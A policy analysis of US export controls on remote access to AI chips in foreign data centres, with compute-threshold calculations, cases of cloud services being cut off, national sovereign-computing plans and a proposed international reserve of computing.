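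The rule controls the chips, not the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

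"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The bureau adds up the TPP available to restricted customers at a site, and apparently counts several small customers together.

Linked sites count as one under the limit, so operators can't avoid it just by spreading chips across buildings. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

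The requirement also applies if the chips' use changes later. A data centre that bought chips to serve local banks would need a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to Alibaba. The requirement also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

Chips that are already in place are harder to control because the exporter can no longer withhold them. Data centres that were providing significant computing to restricted customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Similarly, a nuclear fuel supplier can refuse the next delivery to a customer whose reactor is already loaded. The threat of export restrictions will matter most to data-centre operators who plan to expand or who need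 newer chips to stay competitive.

The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these five countries will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one, although it still needs a licence if its Chinese customers exceed the threshold.

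The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt from the data-centre requirement. This spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the chips that rank videos can also train language models. Somebody has to check that a customer who claims the exemption is using it honestly, and must rely on cloud companies' existing monitoring methods, which have weaknesses.

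Enforcement may be the rule's weakest part. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. The bureau must now enforce the rule worldwide, although Congress's auditors had already found that controls on physical shipments were stretching the bureau.

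Technical checks on a chip's location would help little, because they don't show who is using it. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, at least for Blackwell chips, and officials could use it to look for smuggling. But INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia, where they were supposed to be.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Stan says the licence applies to any data centre, anywhere, and Morrison Foerster calls the control worldwide, but both are describing exports and transfers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary limits the new restrictions to shipments to "overseas data centers", and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing evasion through data centres in third countries.

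Tencent could therefore still rent 15,000 B200s in Virginia without needing a licence under the new rule, unless another restriction applied. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to use American ones, and so favoured closing both routes at once.

Such a move would have some advantages for the United States because the chips would be under American jurisdiction. The government could get information from the provider, and a court could order the provider to cut off access. Russia offered Iran a similar arrangement in 2005, when it proposed enriching Iran's uranium on Russian soil. But Russia would have run the centrifuges itself, whereas a company renting raw computing in Virginia decides what to train and can download the resulting model.

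Chinese companies might not want to move. They have probably rented chips in the United States before, but far less is publicly known about this than about their rentals in Southeast Asia. If Tan is right that they avoid American data centres for fear of surveillance, the gap in the rule matters less than one would expect from the law alone, because this fear would most deter the companies with the most to hide.

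### How much computing the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, and the threshold corresponds to about 760 of these chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of this size running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would perform:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

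3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same calculation shows roughly how large the reported rentals were. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second for the B200, or 36,000 TPP, so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. The table assumes that INF Tech's Blackwell chips were as fast as the B200.

| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | 16-bit operations in 90 days |
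|---|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed without a licence | 758 H100s | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells | 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 45 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster at the threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but about 13 months to perform 10²⁵. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit, so some of those models may have needed much less.

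By this standard the threshold is fairly strict. A customer who stays below it could adapt existing models and train modest ones, but could not train a model near Kaplan's limit in a useful amount of time.

The Tencent deal looks more serious in this light. In three months, 15,000 B200s could do about as much computation as the largest model Kaplan was describing required, though Tencent would need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's to get an equally good model. Tan was less worried about INF Tech, arguing that 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. Kaplan's statement weakens this argument, because over 90 days INF Tech's cluster would fall short of 10²⁶ operations by a factor of about six, and it could run for longer.

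A fixed threshold also becomes more permissive as training methods improve. Egan cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 2.3 × 10²⁴ in a little over three and a half years. A cluster just below the threshold could then train it in 90 days, unless the bureau had lowered the limit.

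Customers could also split the work among unrelated providers, since the rule would not count their sites together unless the sites were linked. Some of the specialists Tang and Tran consulted reasoned that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Under this rule, that would be about 76 H100s, and many more ordinary customers would face questions. Dividing a large training run among distant sites is still harder than running it in one place, so the present threshold at least makes evasion less convenient.

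### Should rivals be able to rent?

The simplest argument for restriction is that if the United States has good reason not to sell a chip to a Chinese company, it has the same reason not to let the company use that chip remotely from Shanghai. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and rapid battlefield decisions, need chips close at hand, but rented chips are good enough for training models and analysing intelligence.

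American model developers also have a commercial interest in restriction. They have invested billions of dollars in their models, and a Chinese competitor that can rent the same chips may catch up sooner and charge less. Nvidia opposes restriction, arguing that access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Alibaba and ByteDance evidently wanted Nvidia's chips, which partly supports its argument, but depending on those chips did not stop them from competing with American models.

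Opponents of restriction argue that the United States would know less about what Chinese developers are doing, since American agencies can now demand information about them from American cloud companies. This is a strong argument for allowing rentals in the United States, and perhaps from American companies abroad. It is much weaker for a data centre in Indonesia owned by a local company, where American agencies have less legal and practical access. The November rule restricts the rentals that American agencies were least able to observe, but customers who lose them may turn to smuggled or Chinese chips and become even harder to observe.

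Both sides also appeal to bargaining power. The United States has used chip licences in negotiations, and secured continued supplies of Chinese rare earths partly by suspending some newly expanded export controls. A licence to buy a chip is worth less to a Chinese company that can rent a better one, so blocking rentals would make the licences more valuable. Tan counters that the United States can impose cloud controls only once. If it did so early, it would gain a little now but have nothing left to threaten when Chinese AI becomes more dangerous.

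Waiting will probably make the threat to cut off American chips less effective, because China is making its own. Developers also keep every model they train in the meantime. The risk of retaliation is a better reason for caution. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. The two governments suspended these measures for a year, but China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs.

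The restrictions also burden countries outside the dispute. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that they could expose weaknesses in Malaysia's data-centre boom, particularly in projects that rely on Chinese demand. Investors there were already worried about financing and returns. Operators elsewhere will have to investigate who owns their customers and may lose some of them. They could respond by buying Chinese chips instead, which is one reason some analysts oppose cloud controls. Separately, host governments want independence.

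Few operators can do that soon, because China is severely short of AI chips to export. The risk is more plausible in the longer term. Tan cites a forecast that over the next five to seven years, Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's. If the region built much of this capacity around Chinese chips, it might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

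Restriction may also speed up China's efforts to replace American chips at home, though Beijing was already pushing its companies to use domestic chips while rentals were lawful. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and they doubt that selling H200s will change its policy. Restriction could still make the companies more willing to comply, because they had more reason to resist Beijing's pressure when they could rent Nvidia's best chips.

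American policy on direct sales also undercuts the restriction on renting. Some researchers estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these chips would provide about 1,300 times the computing that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Actual sales may be far lower, since China limits imports and each sale needs American approval. But American officials would find it very difficult to check how buyers use chips inside China, and could not switch the chips off. The nuclear equivalent would be to license centrifuge exports to a country while restricting the enrichment services it could buy abroad.

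## Would other states accept computing they do not hold?

American policy on remote access mostly concerns which customers to allow, but customers worry about whether the service will continue after a dispute with the supplier's government. Buyers of nuclear fuel learned to ask about this from Tarapur and Eurodif, and buyers of computing have had their own cases to study since 2025.

### How long a customer can carry on

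If a supplier cuts off fuel, the owner of a loaded reactor still has a year or more to negotiate, look for another seller or apply to a fuel bank. A remote computing customer loses access as soon as the provider closes its account.

| What the customer has | How long it can carry on after a cut-off | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A loaded reactor | A year or more, and longer with reserve fuel | The reactor and the spent fuel |
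| Its own chips | Until they wear out, probably several years | Chips, models and data |
| A supplier-run data centre on its soil | No time, unless it seizes the site and can run it | The land and perhaps the building |
| Raw compute rental | No time | Models and data it has already downloaded |
| Model access | No time | Past answers |

A customer that rents raw computing and keeps copies of its weights at home can take them to another provider. It loses this protection if the contract requires the weights to stay on the supplier's servers.

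The damage from losing access also depends on what the computing is used for. A government cut off halfway through a training run loses some weeks, provided it saved its progress elsewhere, while a hospital that uses a remote model to read scans is disrupted immediately.

### Cut-offs in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, as Quell reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court.

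Both accounts could be true. According to Techzine, Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account, so that its other services kept running. It is still unclear who decided to disconnect the account. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told British MPs that the court had turned it off, but Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

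The United States later extended the sanctions to ten more people at the court. American companies that serve them risk fines of $1 million, and criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the Justice Info website, warns that such penalties encourage nervous companies to cut off more than the law requires.

Khan could replace an email account quickly, but the court's other systems are harder to move. Staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw, and in October 2025 the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source package. The court still works with Microsoft and manages its evidence with cloud software from two other American companies.

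The European Union imposed sanctions on the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, by S&P Global's figures. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and messaging services. Nayara complained that Microsoft was also blocking the company's access to its own data, although the company had paid for its licences in full, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

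Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to the Indian company Rediff for temporary email. Rediff (2025), which also publishes news, reported that Microsoft suspended the services on a Monday and restored them that Wednesday, before the court heard the case. Nayara said Microsoft had acted solely on its own interpretation of the European sanctions. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing (2025).

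Microsoft, an American company, had cut off Nayara, an Indian one, because of European law. Customers therefore have to consider every jurisdiction in which a provider does business, as well as its home country. But Nayara had some leverage, because Microsoft has a large business in India and could not easily ignore an Indian court.

Providers also sometimes withdraw services under their own rules. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry was using. In a company document quoted by the Business & Human Rights Centre, Microsoft said it wanted to ensure its services were not used for mass surveillance of civilians. Many people would support that decision, but it gives any defence ministry a reason to be cautious about renting.

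### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and had 90 minutes to comply, according to France 24's *At the mercy of Silicon Valley* (2026). It disabled both models for everyone because sorting users by nationality on a shared service was impractical, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

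The models were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the government feared that hostile users could exploit this through a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent legal process.

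The US government restored access for American customers first. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available worldwide the next day.

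The practical damage was probably limited, because Fable had been public for only three days and most users could fall back on Anthropic's other models. The political reaction was much larger. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenging journalists to find "a more trusted partner than Europe".

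Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. Reiners argues that officials responded hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only legal tool they had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than by shutting off its most profitable companies.

Reiners is probably right about the motive, but customers can lose a service even when no one intends to harm them. Foreign users lost access to these models without notice, because of a risk most of them had nothing to do with. If a fuel supplier had made the same hasty decision and reversed it after 18 days, the customer's reactor would have kept running throughout.

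None of these customers is known to have lost a large cluster of rented chips, so the cases are only indirect evidence about renting computing on a national scale. But they show that providers comply quickly with government orders and that customers find out afterwards. Ordinary faults can have a similar political effect. Euronews reported that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 revived the argument about Europe's dependence on American companies (*Сбой сервисов Microsoft обострил вопрос зависимости Европы от американских IT‑гигантов*, 2026).

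### Other reasons to want chips at home

Even a perfectly reliable provider might see things that a government wants to keep secret. American agencies can demand information about foreigners from American cloud companies, and the provider's own safety checks create another record. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had a real downside with customers. A defence ministry would probably reject such a condition, though a bank might accept it.

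A data centre in the customer's country solves only part of this problem. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's British data centres were "not on wheels", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), which should reassure customers who fear that Microsoft will leave. But the June order applied to people by nationality, wherever the servers were. Milward also said that only about 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from models based in Britain. British customers who want the others have to use data centres abroad.

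Some governments restrict where certain data may go. The US State Department has told its diplomats to argue against many of these rules, according to CyberScoop's opinion piece *No, it’s not ‘unnecessarily burdensome’ to control your own data*, which recommends encryption to protect data while still letting it move. Encryption works well for stored data, but chips normally have to decrypt data to compute with it, so a customer without a trusted execution environment still has to trust whoever runs the machines.

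Microsoft has tried to meet these objections. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European partners would oversee Microsoft engineers' access and that customers could run some of the company's AI software on their own hardware. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reported that customers can also control their encryption keys and work without an outside connection. An article in the American law and national security publication Lawfare calls the big cloud companies' "sovereign" products disingenuous.

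That criticism seems too harsh for the disconnected version, which would keep working if Microsoft closed the account. But this version protects customers by giving them physical possession of the machines, so a supplier's government that favoured renting as a way to keep control would lose most of that control.

Delay is a weaker reason for having chips nearby. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and Delhi is about 12,000 km from the data centres of Virginia. The shortest possible round trip therefore takes:

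24,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.12 seconds

Real connections are slower, but someone waiting for a written answer would hardly notice, and distance makes no difference to a training run whose chips are all in one place. Distance does matter for weapons. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, pointed out after the June shut-off that the most capable models are now used in drones and the systems that defend against them. Both need computing nearby that still works when an enemy has cut the cables.

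Governments also hope domestic data centres will support local engineers and start-ups and improve their own bargaining position. A government with some chips of its own can reject a supplier's new terms and still keep its ministries running. Smaller countries could pool their computing for the same purpose. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

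### What governments have chosen

| Place | Money | Chips | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", announced in 2025 | About 100,000 planned for each of up to five sites | European consortia |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 by late 2025 | Mostly Indian cloud companies |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 funds the Stargate site | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year | American operators, with a fifth for G42 |
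| Africa | Up to $720 million, planned by the company Cassava | 12,000 planned | Cassava |

Foreign suppliers provide more than 80% of the technology the European Union uses and 70% of its cloud services, according to official figures that Nolan cites. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the European Commission proposed a package of laws and investment to reduce this dependence. The Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to attract €422 billion over a decade for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software.

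The Commission has not yet confirmed where the money will come from. Its purchasing rules are also mild, since only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Most member governments have pointed out that few local alternatives exist, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

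Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public bodies off Microsoft's products. In July 2026 Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate over dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026). These decisions concern office software more than AI chips, but they show that worries about being cut off now influence what governments buy.

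India's programme is much cheaper. Private companies supply the chips, and the government subsidises the price so that researchers and start-ups pay about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Most Indian users therefore also rent, but from companies under Indian law. India could not use all 38,000 chips for one large training run, because the chips are of several kinds, belong to several companies and serve many users at once.

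The Emirates have accepted American operators in return for far more chips than they could otherwise have got. The largest plan in Africa comes from a private company, Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025 it announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The planned total of 12,000 chips is still fewer than Tencent agreed to rent from one Japanese provider.

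These choices suggest that governments object less to renting than to depending entirely on a foreign company. All four arrangements keep some computing within reach of local courts or police. The arrangements still depend on foreign technology, because most of the chips come from Nvidia.

### The case for renting

Owning chips is expensive, and owners have to keep them busy to get their money's worth. Cassava's plan works out at up to $60,000 per chip, including the data centres. Spread over a five-year life of 43,800 hours, that is:

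in constant use: $60,000 ÷ 43,800 ≈ $1.37 an hour

in use a quarter of the time: $1.37 × 4 ≈ $5.48 an hour

Owners also pay for electricity and staff. A university that trains a few models a year would do better to rent, while a government that runs the same service day and night might save money by owning. Renters can also use thousands of chips for a month and then none, and the provider replaces old hardware.

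Large cloud companies can also spend more than most governments. Milward said Microsoft was investing about £23 billion in Britain, more than 20 times the budget of India's whole programme. He argued that the countries that gained most from past technologies were often those that adopted them fastest, rather than those that invented them. Copying the infrastructure would be very expensive, so he thinks Britain should concentrate on using AI. Microsoft benefits from this advice, but it is sensible for a country that mainly wants better public services.

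In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, expects that if forty governments each fund a national AI champion, most of them will produce outdated copies for markets that are too small. He points out that the United States, which had no major maker of 5G network equipment, bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud services and software.

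The waste Helberg describes is a real danger. But his comparison with 5G makes his case look stronger than it is, because the United States could choose between several foreign suppliers and none of their governments could have risked threatening it. A small country that rents from American companies has no comparable security. Helberg also does not mention the June shut-off, and Reiners criticises him for ignoring the reasons Europeans want alternatives.

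Some opponents of digital sovereignty think mutual dependence gives better protection than isolation. *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, summarises this argument and expresses doubt that Europe could reproduce large-scale cloud services or frontier AI through industrial policy. Europe has leverage because advanced chipmaking depends on ASML's machines, and Taiwan and South Korea are in a similar position. Mutual dependence would give much less protection to countries without such leverage, such as Chile and Kenya.

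A government that owns chips still depends on the companies that make them. It can't easily repair them without foreign parts, and the supplier can refuse to sell it the next generation. The main advantage of owning even a modest stock, compared with relying on remote access, is that the government would fall behind over several years and could look for other suppliers in the meantime, much as a country with a loaded reactor can.

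### Would more suppliers help?

The Emirates protected their reactors' fuel supply by signing contracts with six companies. A customer for computing could similarly divide its work between Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would help with a technical fault or a commercial dispute, but it would do little against a US government order, which all three companies have to obey. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models, it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

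Real protection requires suppliers that answer to different governments, and for finished models these already exist. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible, because they perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run. An open-weight model running on local chips also cannot be cut off remotely. Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, was behind its American rivals when Nolan wrote.

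A customer that has tested a substitute can leave an American model within days, but there are still few alternatives to American computing for training a large new model. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home, so few foreign customers can threaten to replace Nvidia with Huawei.

Switching to a Chinese supplier would not make a customer independent either. An article by IMD, a Swiss business school, argues that replacing one foreign supplier with another only changes which jurisdiction the customer depends on. That is true of a complete switch, but a customer that keeps both suppliers is safer because neither government alone can stop all its work. The customer does have to pay for systems that can run on either supplier's computing.

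American suppliers may not let a customer keep a Chinese system as a backup. The conditions that G42 accepted on its Chinese ties protect American chips and models, but they also remove the customer's best fallback if America cuts off access. Washington could ask for secure buildings and checks on users and still let a customer keep a separate Chinese system for emergencies. But its current policy is to win market share from China, so it has little wish to allow this.

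Competition would also weaken the conditions. If an American supplier insists on monitoring and a Chinese one doesn't, a customer that dislikes monitoring will prefer the Chinese offer. Nuclear exporters had the same problem and reduced it by agreeing on common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Having several sellers then made a buyer's supply more secure without letting the buyer escape safeguards. American and Chinese AI suppliers have no such shared rules, so each extra supplier reassures customers partly by making conditions easier to avoid.

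Washington could make its own offer more attractive by promising not to interrupt access. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, visited Washington to join an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, his main request was guaranteed access to chips and models. He did not get it, according to Reiners. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that in June the G7 governments also discussed access for "trusted partners". According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, a drawback of this approach is that it would sort allies into those with broad access, those with limited access and those with none.

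### Which customers would accept

Renting suits governments that are on good terms with the supplier's country and need computing occasionally or for work that can wait. A health ministry that wants to adapt a model to a local language could rent chips for a few weeks and download the adapted model's weights. Poorer countries gain most from not having to buy chips, but they also have the least influence over a provider that withdraws access.

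Public services that have to run every day are a harder case. A government could reasonably use a remote model for them if it kept an older open-weight model ready on a small number of its own chips. The backup would give worse answers, but hospitals and tax offices could keep working while the government settled the dispute or changed provider. This arrangement would cost far less than a national training cluster.

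Remote access does not suit armed forces, intelligence agencies or governments that expect American sanctions. It also offers little to governments that want to build an AI industry or negotiate with Washington from a stronger position. Such governments will want their own chips even if renting is cheap and reliable, just as Iran wanted centrifuges even when the fuel was free. The customers most likely to accept remote access would probably never have built a large cluster, so their acceptance would slow the spread of chips less than one might expect from the number of contracts.

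## What a reserve of computing would need

Many customers who would otherwise be content to rent computing have reason to fear losing access without warning. No equivalent of the IAEA's uranium bank is known to exist for AI computing, and the main difficulty in creating one is that computing cannot be stored.

### Capacity instead of a stock

Uranium stored in its cylinders for ten years is as useful as on the day it arrived, but a chip's idle hours are lost, and the chip ages in the meantime. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of renting an Nvidia H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Boxed H100s in a warehouse would have lost much of their value over that period, and would still have needed a building, power and a network before anyone could use them.

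A reserve therefore has to consist of working machines that somebody can hand over quickly. The simplest way to build one is to install chips and leave them idle, which is reliable but wasteful.

A cheaper way is to let lower-priority users run their work on the chips at a discount, on condition that they give up the chips when the reserve needs them. Cloud companies already sell spare capacity this way. The arrangement suits training and scientific computing, because a job that regularly saves its progress loses only the work done since the last save. The main difficulty is more likely to be political. After several quiet years, the discount users will regard the chips as theirs, and their government may hesitate to interrupt its own researchers so that a foreign hospital can use the machines. Regular drills would help show whether the reserve could still get the chips back.

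The reserve could also own no chips and instead pay several providers for the right to use theirs when needed. Such a contract is worth little unless it names particular machines, because providers can run out of chips to rent. SemiAnalysis listed H100s as sold out for immediate rental from February to April 2026, and in September *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* then described a sudden surplus in the autumn. A reserve that had planned to rent chips only when it needed them might have found some in late November, but probably not in March or September.

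| Form of reserve | What the reserve pays for | Likely time to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Every hour, used or not | Minutes | Cost |
| Interruptible chips | The discount to lower-priority users | Minutes to hours | Those users, or their government, may resist |
| Standby contracts | A fee to each provider | Hours to days | Providers may have nothing free, or may be under the same government order |

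### What 10,000 chips would cost

In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 10,000 idle chips would cost:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.74 ≈ $240 million a year

At the median advertised price of $3.53, the reserve would cost $309 million. The uranium bank's donors raised about $150 million once and expected it to last until 2036. The same amount would hold 10,000 chips in reserve for seven and a half months.

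Computing costs less per year when buyers commit for longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by the electrical power of the data centre. Buyers paid about $40 million per megawatt per year on commitments of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At those rates, a 10-megawatt reserve would cost about $400 million a year on short contracts and $97 million to $187 million on five-year ones. A reserve needs a long commitment anyway, so it should get the lower price, though by the fifth year its chips would be well behind the best available.

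Renting the reserved chips to lower-priority users, who would give them up when the reserve needed them, could cut the cost further. If those users paid 70% of the market price, the reserve would have to cover only the other 30%, or $72 million a year for 10,000 H100s. The 70% is an assumption, and the discount would depend on how often the users expected to lose their machines.

Either way, the reserve has to be paid for every year, which leaves it vulnerable to annual budget decisions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Britain's cancelled £900 million supercomputer as an example of how political uncertainty can disrupt public computing projects. A new government can cancel funding for next year's chips much more easily than it can take back uranium that an international agency already owns.

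Ten thousand chips may also be more than the task requires. Running flat out for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a substantial model. Keeping public services going takes much less. To produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a typical word, a model performs about two operations for each weight it uses. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights per token and that 1,000 H100s reach a tenth of their peak speed:

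1,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.10 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

9.9 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 495,000 tokens per second

At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 43 million answers a day. The usable number would be lower because people ask most of their questions during working hours, but it would still cover the ministries and hospitals of a medium-sized country. Leaving 1,000 chips idle costs $24 million a year. A reserve meant only to keep existing services running could therefore be about a tenth the size of one also meant to rescue training runs.

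### Who could use it, and when

A reserve of computing would need to decide on requests faster than the IAEA has to decide on requests for uranium. A loaded reactor runs for a year or more, which gives the IAEA time, but a hospital that has lost access to the model that reads its scans cannot wait for a committee to review its request.

The reserve could instead start service as soon as a customer says it has been cut off, and check the claim afterwards. This would be reckless with uranium, which is hard to recover once released. With computing, the reserve would lose a few days of chip time to a false claim, because the operator can end access as easily as grant it. Once service began, the customer would have perhaps two weeks to show that it had lost its previous service for reasons other than an unpaid bill, a technical fault or its own breach of contract. It should not have to prove who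 ordered the cut-off, which is still unclear in the case of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email.

Eligibility is harder to decide, because computing has no equivalent of the IAEA's annual safeguards findings. Somebody would have to judge whether a country used AI responsibly, and the supplier's government would want a say. If that judgement came after the government had cut a country off, it could raise a complaint and block access to the reserve too. It would be better to certify members once a year and keep each certificate valid until the next review, even if accusations were made in between. The drawback is that a member that misused AI soon after a review might remain eligible for most of a year.

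Limits on use would make such leniency safer. Members could list in advance the services they wanted to protect, such as tax collection, hospitals and emergency calls, and the operator would hold capacity only for those. The scheme would have to exclude military and intelligence work, or few suppliers would agree to it. The scheme would also have to exclude training, except for small adaptations of existing models. The operator would run the machines itself and could watch for long training runs, although methods for telling training from inference still produce false alarms.

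The IAEA's customers pay the full cost of replacing the uranium they take. That would not work for a computing reserve, because almost all of its cost arises before any member makes a claim. Members would have to pay a yearly premium, as they would for insurance. If 20 countries shared the cost equally, each would pay $12 million a year for 10,000 idle chips, or $3.6 million for interruptible ones. Donors could pay the premiums of the poorest members. Charging the market rate for chips used in an emergency would discourage members from keeping them longer than necessary.

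How long customers would need the reserve depends on the market for computing. Nayara lost its email for two days, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. But a customer that permanently loses its provider must find another, which could take months when chips are sold out. Six months of cover seems a reasonable minimum.

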